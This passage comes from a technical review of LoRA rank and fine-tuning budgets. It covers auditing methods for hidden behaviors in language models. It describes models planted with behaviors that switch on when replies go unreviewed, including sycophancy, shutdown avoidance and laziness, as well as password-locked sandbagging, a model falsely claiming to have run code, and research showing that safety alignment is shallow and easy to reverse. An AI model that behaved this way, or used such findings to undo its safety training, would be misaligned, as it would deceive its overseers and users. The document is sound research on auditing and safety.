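SAILS made models safer than ordinary LoRA did at the same rank, so the minimum rank depends partly on how the experimenter trains the adapter. If a behavior appears at rank 64 but not at rank 8, the larger adapter may have had room to learn something new, or the rank 8 adapter may have failed because of a poor learning rate, choice of layers or number of training steps.

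### Learning rate and scale

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Thinking Machines tuned it separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning in 14 Llama and Qwen models, and LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. In runs of under about 100 steps, the best ratio seemed closer to 15. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes the model slowly at first and a short run benefits from larger steps. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a ratio of about 33 in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Its runs were also short (78 to 625 steps) and the rates tested were widely spaced, which may explain the higher figure.

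An experimenter who uses the same learning rate for both methods therefore puts the adapter at a disadvantage. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), ordinary LoRA scored 52.8% on GSM8K at a very low rate of one in a million, while a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times as large, so it could learn at a rate that left ordinary LoRA undertrained. At its best rate, ordinary LoRA beat most of the variants. In Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment study, a rank-1 adapter learned nothing at the lowest rate they tried.

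Implementations also multiply $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where the experimenter chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 32$, the multiplier falls from 32 at rank 1 to 0.125 at rank 256. Thinking Machines found that this scaling keeps the best learning rate nearly the same at every rank, and could not improve on it. But Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that a rank-256 adapter did much better with $\alpha = 512$ than with 32 or 256, at every learning rate they tried. In their setting, someone who raised the rank without changing $\alpha$ could have wrongly concluded that the extra rank didn't help.

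### Adapted layers

Thinking Machines compared two adapters of nearly equal size on Llama 3.1 8B. One changed the feed-forward matrices at rank 128 (0.24 billion parameters), and the other changed the attention matrices at rank 256 (0.25 billion). The attention adapter did worse despite its higher rank. Thinking Machines suggests that the layers with the most parameters, which in these models are the feed-forward layers, have the most influence on how training proceeds. A lack of storage probably doesn't explain the gap, because attention adapters also learned more slowly on a small dataset.

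The minimum rank needed to override a given fact also depends on how many blocks the experimenter adapts. *Behemoth* (2026) uses a small model trained on synthetic facts. The model's matrices have a full rank of 256. A rank-64 adapter could override a fact by changing a single block, while a rank-32 adapter generally had to change several.

### Batch size and number of steps

Batch size is the number of examples averaged over in each training step, so larger batches mean fewer steps on a fixed amount of data. Training on 10,000 examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. A likely reason is that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix.

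Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on hard math problems. They made one pass through the data and used the same learning rate at every rank. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Rank | Batch of 64 (674 steps) | Batch of 128 (337 steps) | Batch of 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
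| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Rank 1 scored 79.3% with batches of 64, so the high ranks didn't fail for lack of capacity. With the largest batches, the rank-8 adapter scored only 20.3% because its training ended after 168 steps, while it was still improving.

Thinking Machines trained the same base model on a larger set of problems from the same source, tuned the learning rate for each rank, and saw almost identical progress at every rank. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse. In their runs, full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three random seeds with a spread of 7.6 points, so a difference of a few points between two ranks means little if each had only one run.

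Two other papers trace conflicting results about LoRA variants to poor tuning. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) attributes the conflicts to batch size alone, while *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), which re-tested ten methods, attributes them to the learning rate. Batch size and learning rate can't each be the only cause, but both papers report that well-tuned ordinary LoRA often matches the variants.

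Even a well-tuned adapter may need a higher rank during training than in its final form. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that compressed corrupted adapters to recover useful behavior. The adapters were trained at different ranks, then all compressed to rank 1 with one-bit precision. After compression, those trained at rank 1 scored about 60% on GSM8K, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 scored 78–81%. A rank-1 adapter could therefore reach the higher score, but training at rank 1 did not find one that did. Part of the recovery came from shrinking the update, so the result is better evidence about training than about how much capacity a math skill needs.

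Failure at a low rank is therefore weak evidence that a behavior requires new knowledge. The evidence is stronger if the experimenter has tuned the learning rate and $\alpha$ for each rank, adapted the feed-forward matrices, and trained until the score stopped improving.

### A rank sweep in question answering

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, show how hard a rank sweep is to interpret without that tuning. They fine-tuned two instruction-following models at ranks 8 to 128 on broad knowledge (MMLU), medical questions (MedMCQA) and math (GSM8K). These are some of their results, in percent:

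| Model and test | Before training | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 37.0 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.7 | 65.4 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 58.3 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MedMCQA | 11.3 | 27.2 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 27.7 |

Rank made almost no difference to MMLU scores but changed math scores by several points. If a higher minimum rank meant more new content, Qwen would have learned more new content from math problems than from a knowledge test. But Rathore and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and kept the learning rate fixed, so the best rank for math may have done best only because it suited those settings.

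Qwen's starting score of 11.3% on MedMCQA is also suspicious, because guessing on the four-option questions would give 25%. The grader accepted only exact matches, so the model was probably losing points for its answer format. Learning a format takes little capacity, which could explain why rank 8 was enough. Llama's math score fell at every rank and fell most with full fine-tuning, so there is no minimum budget for improving it.

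### When an adapter runs out of room

Dataset size affects the minimum rank because more data can contain more to learn. Thinking Machines trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on instruction-following and reasoning data. At first they improved along the same curve as full fine-tuning. The low-rank adapters then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, and continued to learn, but more slowly. A rank that matches full fine-tuning on a small dataset may therefore be too low for a larger one, even if the extra examples are of the same kind.

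O'Neill and colleagues found that with 5,000 examples, the benefit of increasing rank leveled off at about 64. Rank 8 was worse by only 0.009 to 0.014 bits per token, and going from 64 to 128 gained at most about 0.001. They did not retune the learning rate for each rank. In a separate comparison with full fine-tuning, rank-64 adapters recovered a median of 98% of the improvement, but full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched pairs. Rank 64 would therefore typically be enough here if an adapter had to recover 95% of the improvement, but almost never if it had to match full fine-tuning.

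Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity. Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 10,000 math problems and 32 answers to each. Each reward carried at most one bit, so the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, well below the roughly 5.2 million that such an adapter can store. The adapter could therefore have stored all the information in the rewards, whether or not the skill was latent.

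Biderman and colleagues had earlier judged LoRA less favorably. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and math, using either large collections of raw text or smaller sets of questions with answers. The table gives their best reported scores, on programming problems for the code models and on GSM8K for the math models.

| Training data | Tokens | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | up to 20 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
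| Math web pages | up to 20 billion | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions and answers | 73 million | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Math questions and answers | 103 million | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Capacity explains most of this pattern. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters and can store roughly 1.3 billion bits. Thinking Machines estimates that memorizing a typical dataset takes at most about one bit per token. By that estimate, 20 billion tokens could require about 15 times the adapter's capacity, while either set of questions and answers would fit easily. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls short when the data resembles pretraining.

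The two studies' results still don't fully agree. On the coding questions, a rank-64 adapter scored only 41.7% after four passes, although it could store about 320 million bits. The adapter may have learned too slowly. On the math questions, the rank-256 adapter took eight passes to reach its best score, while full fine-tuning came within 0.1 points of its own best after two. The studies also used different measures. Thinking Machines compared losses in supervised training, while Biderman and colleagues counted correct programs and answers.

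Rank 64 was nearly enough for math, with a score of 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that math needed a lower rank than code because English math problems are closer to the pretraining text. They may be right to infer prior knowledge from the low rank. But the math dataset consists of rewritten problems from two benchmarks, so the lower rank may also reflect less distinct information per token.

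LoRA also did less damage to other abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 54.5% after full fine-tuning. An adapter may leave other abilities intact because it uses LoRA, so intact abilities don't show that the trained behavior was latent.

### The rank an adapter uses

The nominal rank, which the experimenter sets, is only an upper limit on an update's rank. Stable rank, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied to a model's existing abilities, can also show how evenly the update spreads over the directions available to it. It is the sum of the update's squared singular values (the strengths of its separate directions), also called the squared Frobenius norm, divided by the square of the largest singular value. An update with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but its stable rank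 is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.03. If all four values were 10, the stable rank would be 4.

LoRA updates often have a low stable rank. In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B at rank 32 and found a stable rank of only 1.06 in one feed-forward matrix. Values were similarly low across layers and datasets. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised the nominal rank of RoBERTa adapters from 1 to the full width of the layer and found that the stable rank grew far more slowly. Kazakov and Javat used a different measure of effective rank and got 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0 at nominal ranks of 8, 64 and 256.

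A behavior that "needs rank 32" may therefore come from an update close to rank 1. The weaker directions could still matter, because a small change in the right direction can affect behavior more than a large one elsewhere. Lion and colleagues also redesigned the adapter to spread its changes more evenly, which raised the stable rank in that feed-forward matrix to 5.49 and improved scores on several benchmarks. LoRA's low stable rank therefore partly reflects how it trains, not just what the task requires.

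### New directions that the task doesn't need

LoRA can also make an update look newer than it is. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest singular directions of weight matrices before and after training. LoRA added strong directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even when it reached the same accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256 and were absent from a rank-2,048 adapter trained on math.

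These directions are a poor sign of new knowledge. In one math model, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the trained task fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's other abilities fell by a third. The number of intruders also depended on the learning rate and on $\alpha$. A direction can also be unlike every original direction and still be a mixture of them. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

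### High-rank changes that may not need to be

When training can change every weight, the update usually has a high rank. Biderman and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model on code and counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance in the weight changes. After the first 0.25 billion tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times a typical adapter's rank, and it grew with further training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that updates from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, even though at least 68.5% of the parameters stayed effectively the same.

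Small random changes can produce such figures. Suppose an update has one direction of strength 10 that carries the behavior, and 4,095 others of strength 0.5 that do nothing useful. About 3,650 directions are then needed to account for 90% of the update's variance. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), a supervised fine-tuning update had 97% of full rank by one common count, but the difference between two random initializations, which is pure noise, had 99.6%. Biderman and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out a low-rank solution.

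A better test is to remove most of the directions and check whether the behavior remains. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the strongest direction of each matrix's change and rescales it to the size of the whole update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model reasons almost as well as the fully trained one, and restoring more directions helps little.

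*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own answers. Keeping only the strongest 1% of directions, rescaled in the same way, preserved all of the gain on two sets of competition problems. Doing the same after supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced performance. Supervised fine-tuning may need more directions, but the rescaling may also have amplified the wrong ones, and training an adapter at low rank from the start might have produced a different solution.

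## Comparing models under a limited budget

A poor learning rate or choice of layers can raise the rank that a behavior seems to need, so no fixed threshold can separate latent behaviors from new ones. Comparing models under the same training rules out many more explanations than a single result can. If a rank-8 adapter fails to make a chatbot rude, the chatbot may lack the disposition, or the training may have been too short. If the same training makes a second chatbot rude, the difference probably comes from the chatbots, because short training would have limited both. The settings may still suit one model better than the other.

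### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can test such comparisons on models whose hidden abilities they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Good performance with the password shows that the ability is still there. They then tried to restore that performance without the password.

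A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a locked model's performance, and demonstrations from one subject often restored it in others. Multiple-choice questions required hundreds of examples, perhaps because choosing one of four letters conveys at most two bits of information. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases, but only if the locked model sometimes gave good answers that training could reward.

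The number of examples needed to unlock a model's ability depended on when the model learned to hide it. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models that learned the lock through later fine-tuning with models that had it from the start of training. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, even though both groups had the ability.

Light training can also improve a model that isn't hiding any ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised the scores of some honest models as well as deliberately underperforming ones, which led to false alarms. An auditor therefore needs to know how much an honest model gains from the same training.

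### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. A common check is to retrain the model on the removed facts and count how many steps it takes to recover them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this count has no reliable baseline. If the model recovers the facts after 50 steps, the retraining may have exposed knowledge that was still in the weights or taught it again.

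Their solution is to train on some of the facts and test on others:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining can't have taught the model the facts in the test, so any facts it recovers must still have been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

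Deeb and Roger also ran the test on a model that had never seen the facts, which were random birth years for invented people. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is evidence against the possibility that the retraining had taught the model some general trick for answering the questions.

A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birth years, then tried three methods of unlearning them. After two of the methods, retraining recovered little. Unlearning may have removed the facts, or it may have hidden each one separately, so that recovering some didn't recover the rest. Failing to recover facts by prompting is even weaker evidence that they are gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), changes at inference time and other light modifications didn't restore unlearned knowledge, but retraining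 the weights did.

The format of the training data also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences about other people brought back unlearned facts when the sentences had the same format as those facts, but training on sentences about the same people in a different format did not. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that even training on unrelated logical clauses mostly reversed the weight change that had erased a clause. A control dataset should therefore match the main one in format as well as subject.

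Sometimes the control model can work out the missing facts for itself. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied models that represent people, places and other entities as vectors and use them to rank possible facts. A model retrained without certain facts can partly infer them from the others. They therefore gave the unlearned model and this control the same further training and compared their gains:

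$$\text{Leakage} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $U$ is the unlearned model's score on the forgotten facts and $C$ is the control's. If the unlearned model rises from 10 to 40 and the control from 12 to 25, the leakage is 30 − 13 = 17 points. Two recent unlearning methods leaked in every setting that Fazel and colleagues tested.

Leakage can also be negative. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits regained it less readily than a control retrained without that class, but with celebrity photographs, the unlearned generators regained more than the control. Slow relearning may therefore result from earlier training that made the behavior harder to learn, rather than from a lack of information about it.

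### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues apply the same idea to dispositions. They look for behaviors that a model can produce but shows only in contexts an auditor may not think to test. Their method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Write a few hundred obvious examples of the suspected behavior, without the context that triggers it.
2. Choose a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters and freeze the rest.
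3. Train for a fixed number of steps, usually 100, and regularly score the model's answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with other fractions, including 100%.
5. Do the same with a control model that lacks the behavior, or with control behaviors that the model isn't known to have.

Some behaviors are harder to learn than others even when every parameter can change. They therefore divide the score at each fraction by the score at 100%:

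$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(100\%)}$$

Here $e(p)$ is the behavior's score after training a fraction $p$ of the parameters. If $e$ is 32 at 5% and 50 at 100%, then $R$ is 0.64 at 5%. Kane and colleagues predict that $R$ will be higher for a behavior the model already has.

### Models with planted behaviors

They first tested the method on five pairs of models made from Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model misbehaved when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies, and behaved well otherwise. The other always behaved well. The five behaviors were:

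- **Sycophancy.** Agreeing with a user's faulty reasoning.
- **Risk omission.** Ignoring an obvious danger in the user's plans.
- **Shutdown avoidance.** Arguing against replacing or switching off an AI system.
- **Impulsivity.** Recommending a tempting option that is worse in the long run.
- **Laziness.** Stopping partway through a list of tasks.

Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models in each pair. These attacks tested whether a model would admit to or describe its behavior, so an auditor who mentioned unreviewed replies could still have triggered the behavior directly. Limited-parameter fine-tuning did distinguish them. With 5% of parameters trainable, the model with the planted behavior scored higher than its control in all five cases. The gap was usually largest with 3% to 10% of parameters trainable, but for laziness it was largest with 10% to 50%.

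The models in each pair differed in how much they had trained as well as in the planted behavior. The misbehaving models had trained on about 7,200 examples each and their controls on about 3,600, with the same number of passes over the data. The extra training might have made the misbehaving models easier to change in general.

To address this problem, Kane and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained each of the five misbehaving models on examples of all five behaviors. If one model were easy to change in general, it would learn all five behaviors quickly, and if one behavior were easy to learn in general, every model would learn it quickly. Instead, with 5% of parameters trainable, four of the five models learned their own planted behavior, but not the others, almost as fully as with all parameters trainable.

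Laziness was the exception, as all five models struggled to learn it, including the one that was already lazy. Kane and colleagues suspect the format is the cause, since laziness involves lists and the other behaviors involve prose. The examples may also contain little to learn from. A lazy answer that translates six of ten phrases can match a diligent one word for word until it stops, so only the stopping point teaches the model to be lazy. An auditor who had looked only at the already lazy model's share of the full effect at 5% would have missed its laziness.

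Kane and colleagues next tested models from AuditBench. Other researchers had made these models by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to plant behaviors in them, and had also trained them not to confess. Kane and colleagues used only examples related to each planted behavior. For a model that invents citations, the examples added a wrong author to a real paper. For a model that is skeptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety reviews and urged developers to release AI systems quickly. All seven models they tested learned the related behavior more readily than Qwen3-14B did. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of adapter parameters were trainable.

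These seven were favorable cases because Kane and colleagues screened 13 models and excluded six that did not show their planted behavior clearly enough. Qwen3-14B also had none of the extra fine-tuning, so it is a weaker control than those in the five pairs.

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. An AI investigator that could see these shifts identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. A disposition that developed during ordinary training might leave a weaker trace, so success on planted behaviors may overstate how well an audit would work on natural ones.

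### Behaviors that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues therefore also tested two behaviors that no one had intended. Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses apparent distress after repeated failures in a long conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any.

Each model had two control behaviors. Gemma learned to answer English questions in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. Qwen3.6 learned to lash out at users and to recommend hard drugs. An automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made Qwen3.6 falsely claim to have run code. The search found no prompts that produced either of Qwen3.6's control behaviors, despite more than 900,000 attempts for each.

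| Model and behavior | Score before training (0–100) | $R$ at 5% of adapter parameters | Smallest fraction where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, distress | 15 | 0.89 | already present |
| Gemma, Greek answers | 0 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Gemma, bird references | 0 | 0.00 | 15% |
| Qwen3.6, false claims of running code | at most 1 | 0.64 | 5% or less |
| Qwen3.6, lashing out | at most 1 | 0.00 | 10% |
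| Qwen3.6, recommending hard drugs | at most 1 | 0.00 | 15% |

Gemma's $R$ of 0.89 makes the result look stronger than it is, because $R$ doesn't subtract the 15 that Gemma already scored for distress before training. Its score was 35 after training 5% of the adapter and 39 after training all of it, so the smaller budget recovered (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or 83% of the gain. The full run had also reached 61 after 20 steps before falling back, and dividing 35 by that peak instead of the final score would give an $R$ of 0.57. The 95% confidence interval for the original $R$ was wide, from 0.60 to 1.27.

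Gemma also learned to express distress with a smaller share of its adapter than Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, two models not known to express it. But these models come from different developers, and the same learning rate may not suit them equally.

The Qwen3.6 result is the best evidence for the method. All three behaviors started from about zero in the same model, and the search had independently identified the one the model was prone to. That behavior scored 0.64 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78), while the controls scored zero.

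Even so, the three behaviors differ in other ways. Developers train assistants not to abuse users or promote drugs, and that training may have made both control behaviors unusually hard to learn. One AI model wrote the examples of the control behaviors and another wrote the false claims about code, so differences in writing style may also have mattered. A better control would be another kind of false claim that Qwen3.6 never makes, with examples written by the model that wrote the false claims about code.

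### Why the signal disappears at both ends

The comparison is useful only at intermediate budgets. If too few parameters can change, neither the target behavior nor the control appears. If all of them can change, both appear, and $R$ equals 1 for every behavior by definition, so it can't show a difference.

The logistic curve from the discussion of intrinsic dimension illustrates this. Suppose a hidden behavior reaches half its full score when 3% of parameters are trainable, a control behavior reaches half of its own at 20%, and the steepness $k$ is 2 for both. These values are invented.

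| Trainable parameters | Hidden behavior | Control behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 0% |
| 5% | 74% | 6% |
| 10% | 92% | 20% |
| 20% | 98% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% |

For two curves of this shape, the gap is widest at the geometric mean of their halfway points, which here is $\sqrt{3 \times 20} \approx 8\%$. An auditor doesn't know the halfway points in advance, and could easily miss the gap by testing only one fraction. Kane and colleagues found the best separation at 3–10% for most of the paired models and at 10–20% for AuditBench, so the best fraction may depend on the setup.

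### Ease of learning, not capacity

Even 5% of the adapter's parameters had more than enough room for the control behaviors, so their failure at 5% must have had another cause. Kane and colleagues used rank-32 adapters for Gemma and Qwen3.6. On the smaller Llama 3 8B, a rank-32 adapter on every matrix has about 84 million parameters, and 5% of them is 4.2 million. At 2 bits per parameter, these could store about 8.4 million bits, or more than 1,200 copies of the price list in the opening example. Randomly chosen parameters may each store somewhat less than those in a complete adapter, but recommending drugs or mentioning birds must take far less than 8.4 million bits.

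The number of steps is a more likely limit. Adam, the usual optimizer for such training, moves each trainable parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. With the learning rate of 0.0001 that Kane and colleagues used for these models, 100 steps would move a parameter by about 0.01 at most. Making fewer parameters trainable therefore reduces how much training can change the model in a given number of steps. A small change may be enough for a behavior the model is already close to showing, but not for one it is far from.

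Kane and colleagues report that models without a behavior need either more steps or more trainable parameters to learn it, which fits this explanation. One could test it directly by training the same 5% for much longer. If the control behaviors then appeared, capacity could not have been the limit.

The method therefore measures how easily a model learns a behavior, much as EDL reflects how quickly its predictions improve. A low value of $R$ doesn't show that training had to teach the model a new ability. Gemma could already write Greek and talk about birds, the two control behaviors, when a user asked, but it had little tendency to do either unprompted.

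### What an auditor still needs

Kane and colleagues report no false positive or false negative rates, and they did not compare the method with other auditing tools under realistic conditions. An auditor also has to suspect a behavior and write examples of it before testing for it. The AuditBench results show that the examples need not match the behavior exactly, but nobody has measured how far they can differ from it before the method fails.

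A positive result doesn't show when the behavior occurs. An auditor could learn from it that a model is prone to ignoring risks, but not that the model does so when it expects no review. The auditor would still have to search for the trigger to find out how often the behavior might appear in use.

### A protocol for the two chatbots

Suppose an auditor has the original model from which the rude chatbot and the price-list chatbot were trained, along with both training sets, and wants to know which behavior was latent in the original. The following protocol combines the methods above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

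**Matched controls.** The auditor trains copies of the original on each target behavior and on controls in the same format:

- For rudeness, one control answers the same customers in formal legal language, a style that a prompt can easily bring out. Another ends each reply with a code from an invented table that links products to random numbers. The first should behave like a latent disposition and the second like new knowledge.
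- For the price list, the control is a decoy list with the same products but random prices. If the original knows nothing about the real prices, it should learn both lists equally fast.
- A further control is a copy of the original that has learned the real list but recites it only after a password. It shows what the results should look like when the prices are present but hidden.

The auditor uses two sets of budgets. The first tests ease of learning. The auditor trains 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of a rank-16 adapter for 100 steps, with identical settings for targets and controls. The second tests capacity, using adapters of 13 and 224 parameters. The auditor tunes the learning rate for each of these sizes and trains until the score stops improving. The larger adapter can hold at most 269 of the 500 prices, so neither can store the whole list, however long it trains.

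The auditor should repeat each run with at least five random seeds, choosing a new set of trainable parameters for each seed and using that same set for the target and its controls. The auditor should also choose the main fraction for comparison in advance and report all the others. Picking the fraction with the largest gap afterward would make chance differences look meaningful.

The auditor trains the model on 400 of the prices and tests it on the 100 held out. A guess at four unpredictable digits is right once in 10,000 tries, so the expected number of correct guesses across the 100 prices is 0.01. Even two or three correct answers would suggest that the model already knew some prices or that the prices follow a pattern. For rudeness, the auditor trains the model on complaints about deliveries and tests it on recipes, homework and travel. Questions about values would show whether the change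 goes beyond tone, as a change of persona should.

The auditor should compare gains over the starting score as well as values of $R$, because a behavior that is already present can inflate $R$. The main patterns can then be read as follows:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rudeness appears at low fractions and spreads to other subjects, as the legal style does, while the product codes need much more | Rudeness was a latent disposition |
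| Rudeness and the product codes appear at the same fractions | The test found no sign of a special tendency to be rude |
| Rudeness appears only in replies about deliveries | The model learned a narrow habit, which is weak evidence of a change in persona |
| The original learns the real and decoy lists equally fast and gets none of the held-out prices, but the password-locked copy recovers many | Fine-tuning taught the price list |
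| The original recovers held-out real prices but no held-out decoy prices | Some of the real prices were already in the model, or it could infer them |
| The original learns the real list faster but gets no held-out prices | The real prices follow some pattern, such as often ending in 9, that makes them easier to learn |
| The password-locked copy also fails to recover held-out prices | The test can't detect hidden prices, so the original's failure means little |
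| A target behavior takes longer to learn than the product codes | Earlier training may have suppressed it, or the examples may be hard to learn from |

The tiny adapters provide a separate check. A 13-parameter adapter is too small to supply the vocabulary and social knowledge behind insults, so if it makes the chatbot reliably rude on many subjects, the model already had that knowledge. Failure to make the chatbot rude would not show that rudeness was new. If an adapter this small appeared to recite all 500 prices, the prices would most likely have been in the model already or have leaked into the test prompts.

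## What small budgets say about the depth of alignment training

If a small adapter can install or remove safe behavior, it is tempting to conclude that alignment training is shallow. But researchers use "deep" in at least five senses:

- **Information.** How many bits training added to the model.
- **Directions.** How many independent directions the change uses.
- **Reversal.** How much further training it takes to undo the change.
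- **Coverage.** How many kinds of situation the trained behavior extends to.
- **Position.** How far into an answer the training still has an effect.

A minimum budget gives direct evidence only about information and directions, and it sets only an upper bound on each. The other three can vary independently of both. The earlier chatbot that refuses questions about half of a product catalog had to learn 10,000 bits, but its training covers only the catalog, may affect only the first word of each answer, and could be undone by blocking one direction. A chatbot that has become kinder to everyone may have learned very few bits, but the change can show in every sentence of every conversation.

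### Safety in the first few tokens

The best-known argument that alignment is shallow is that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat versions opened about 96% of their answers with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". Making the base models begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma, without any further training.

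They also measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each point in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{t} \pi_{\text{chat}}(t \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to token $k$, and $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When an answer already began harmfully, the chat models continued with harmful content more than half the time. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People rarely write examples that start to comply and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice at stopping partway.

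These results don't show that safety training added little information. The experimenters started every answer with the same opening, so the base models never had to distinguish requests to refuse from requests to answer. Learning that distinction can take many bits.

How far into an answer safety training has an effect also depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect further into the answer and made several attacks less successful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training.

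*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer. The signal was weak at the answer's tokens but strong when the experimenters inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In that case, the shallow part is the link between recognizing harm and acting on it.

### Drift back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a case about reversal. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, and ask what happens when a little new data disturbs a model that fits a huge pretraining set $D_p$ and a small alignment set $D_a$. They derive that the fit to each set worsens roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

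$$\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_p} \approx \frac{|D_p|}{|D_a|}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the losses in compression. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data should deteriorate about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

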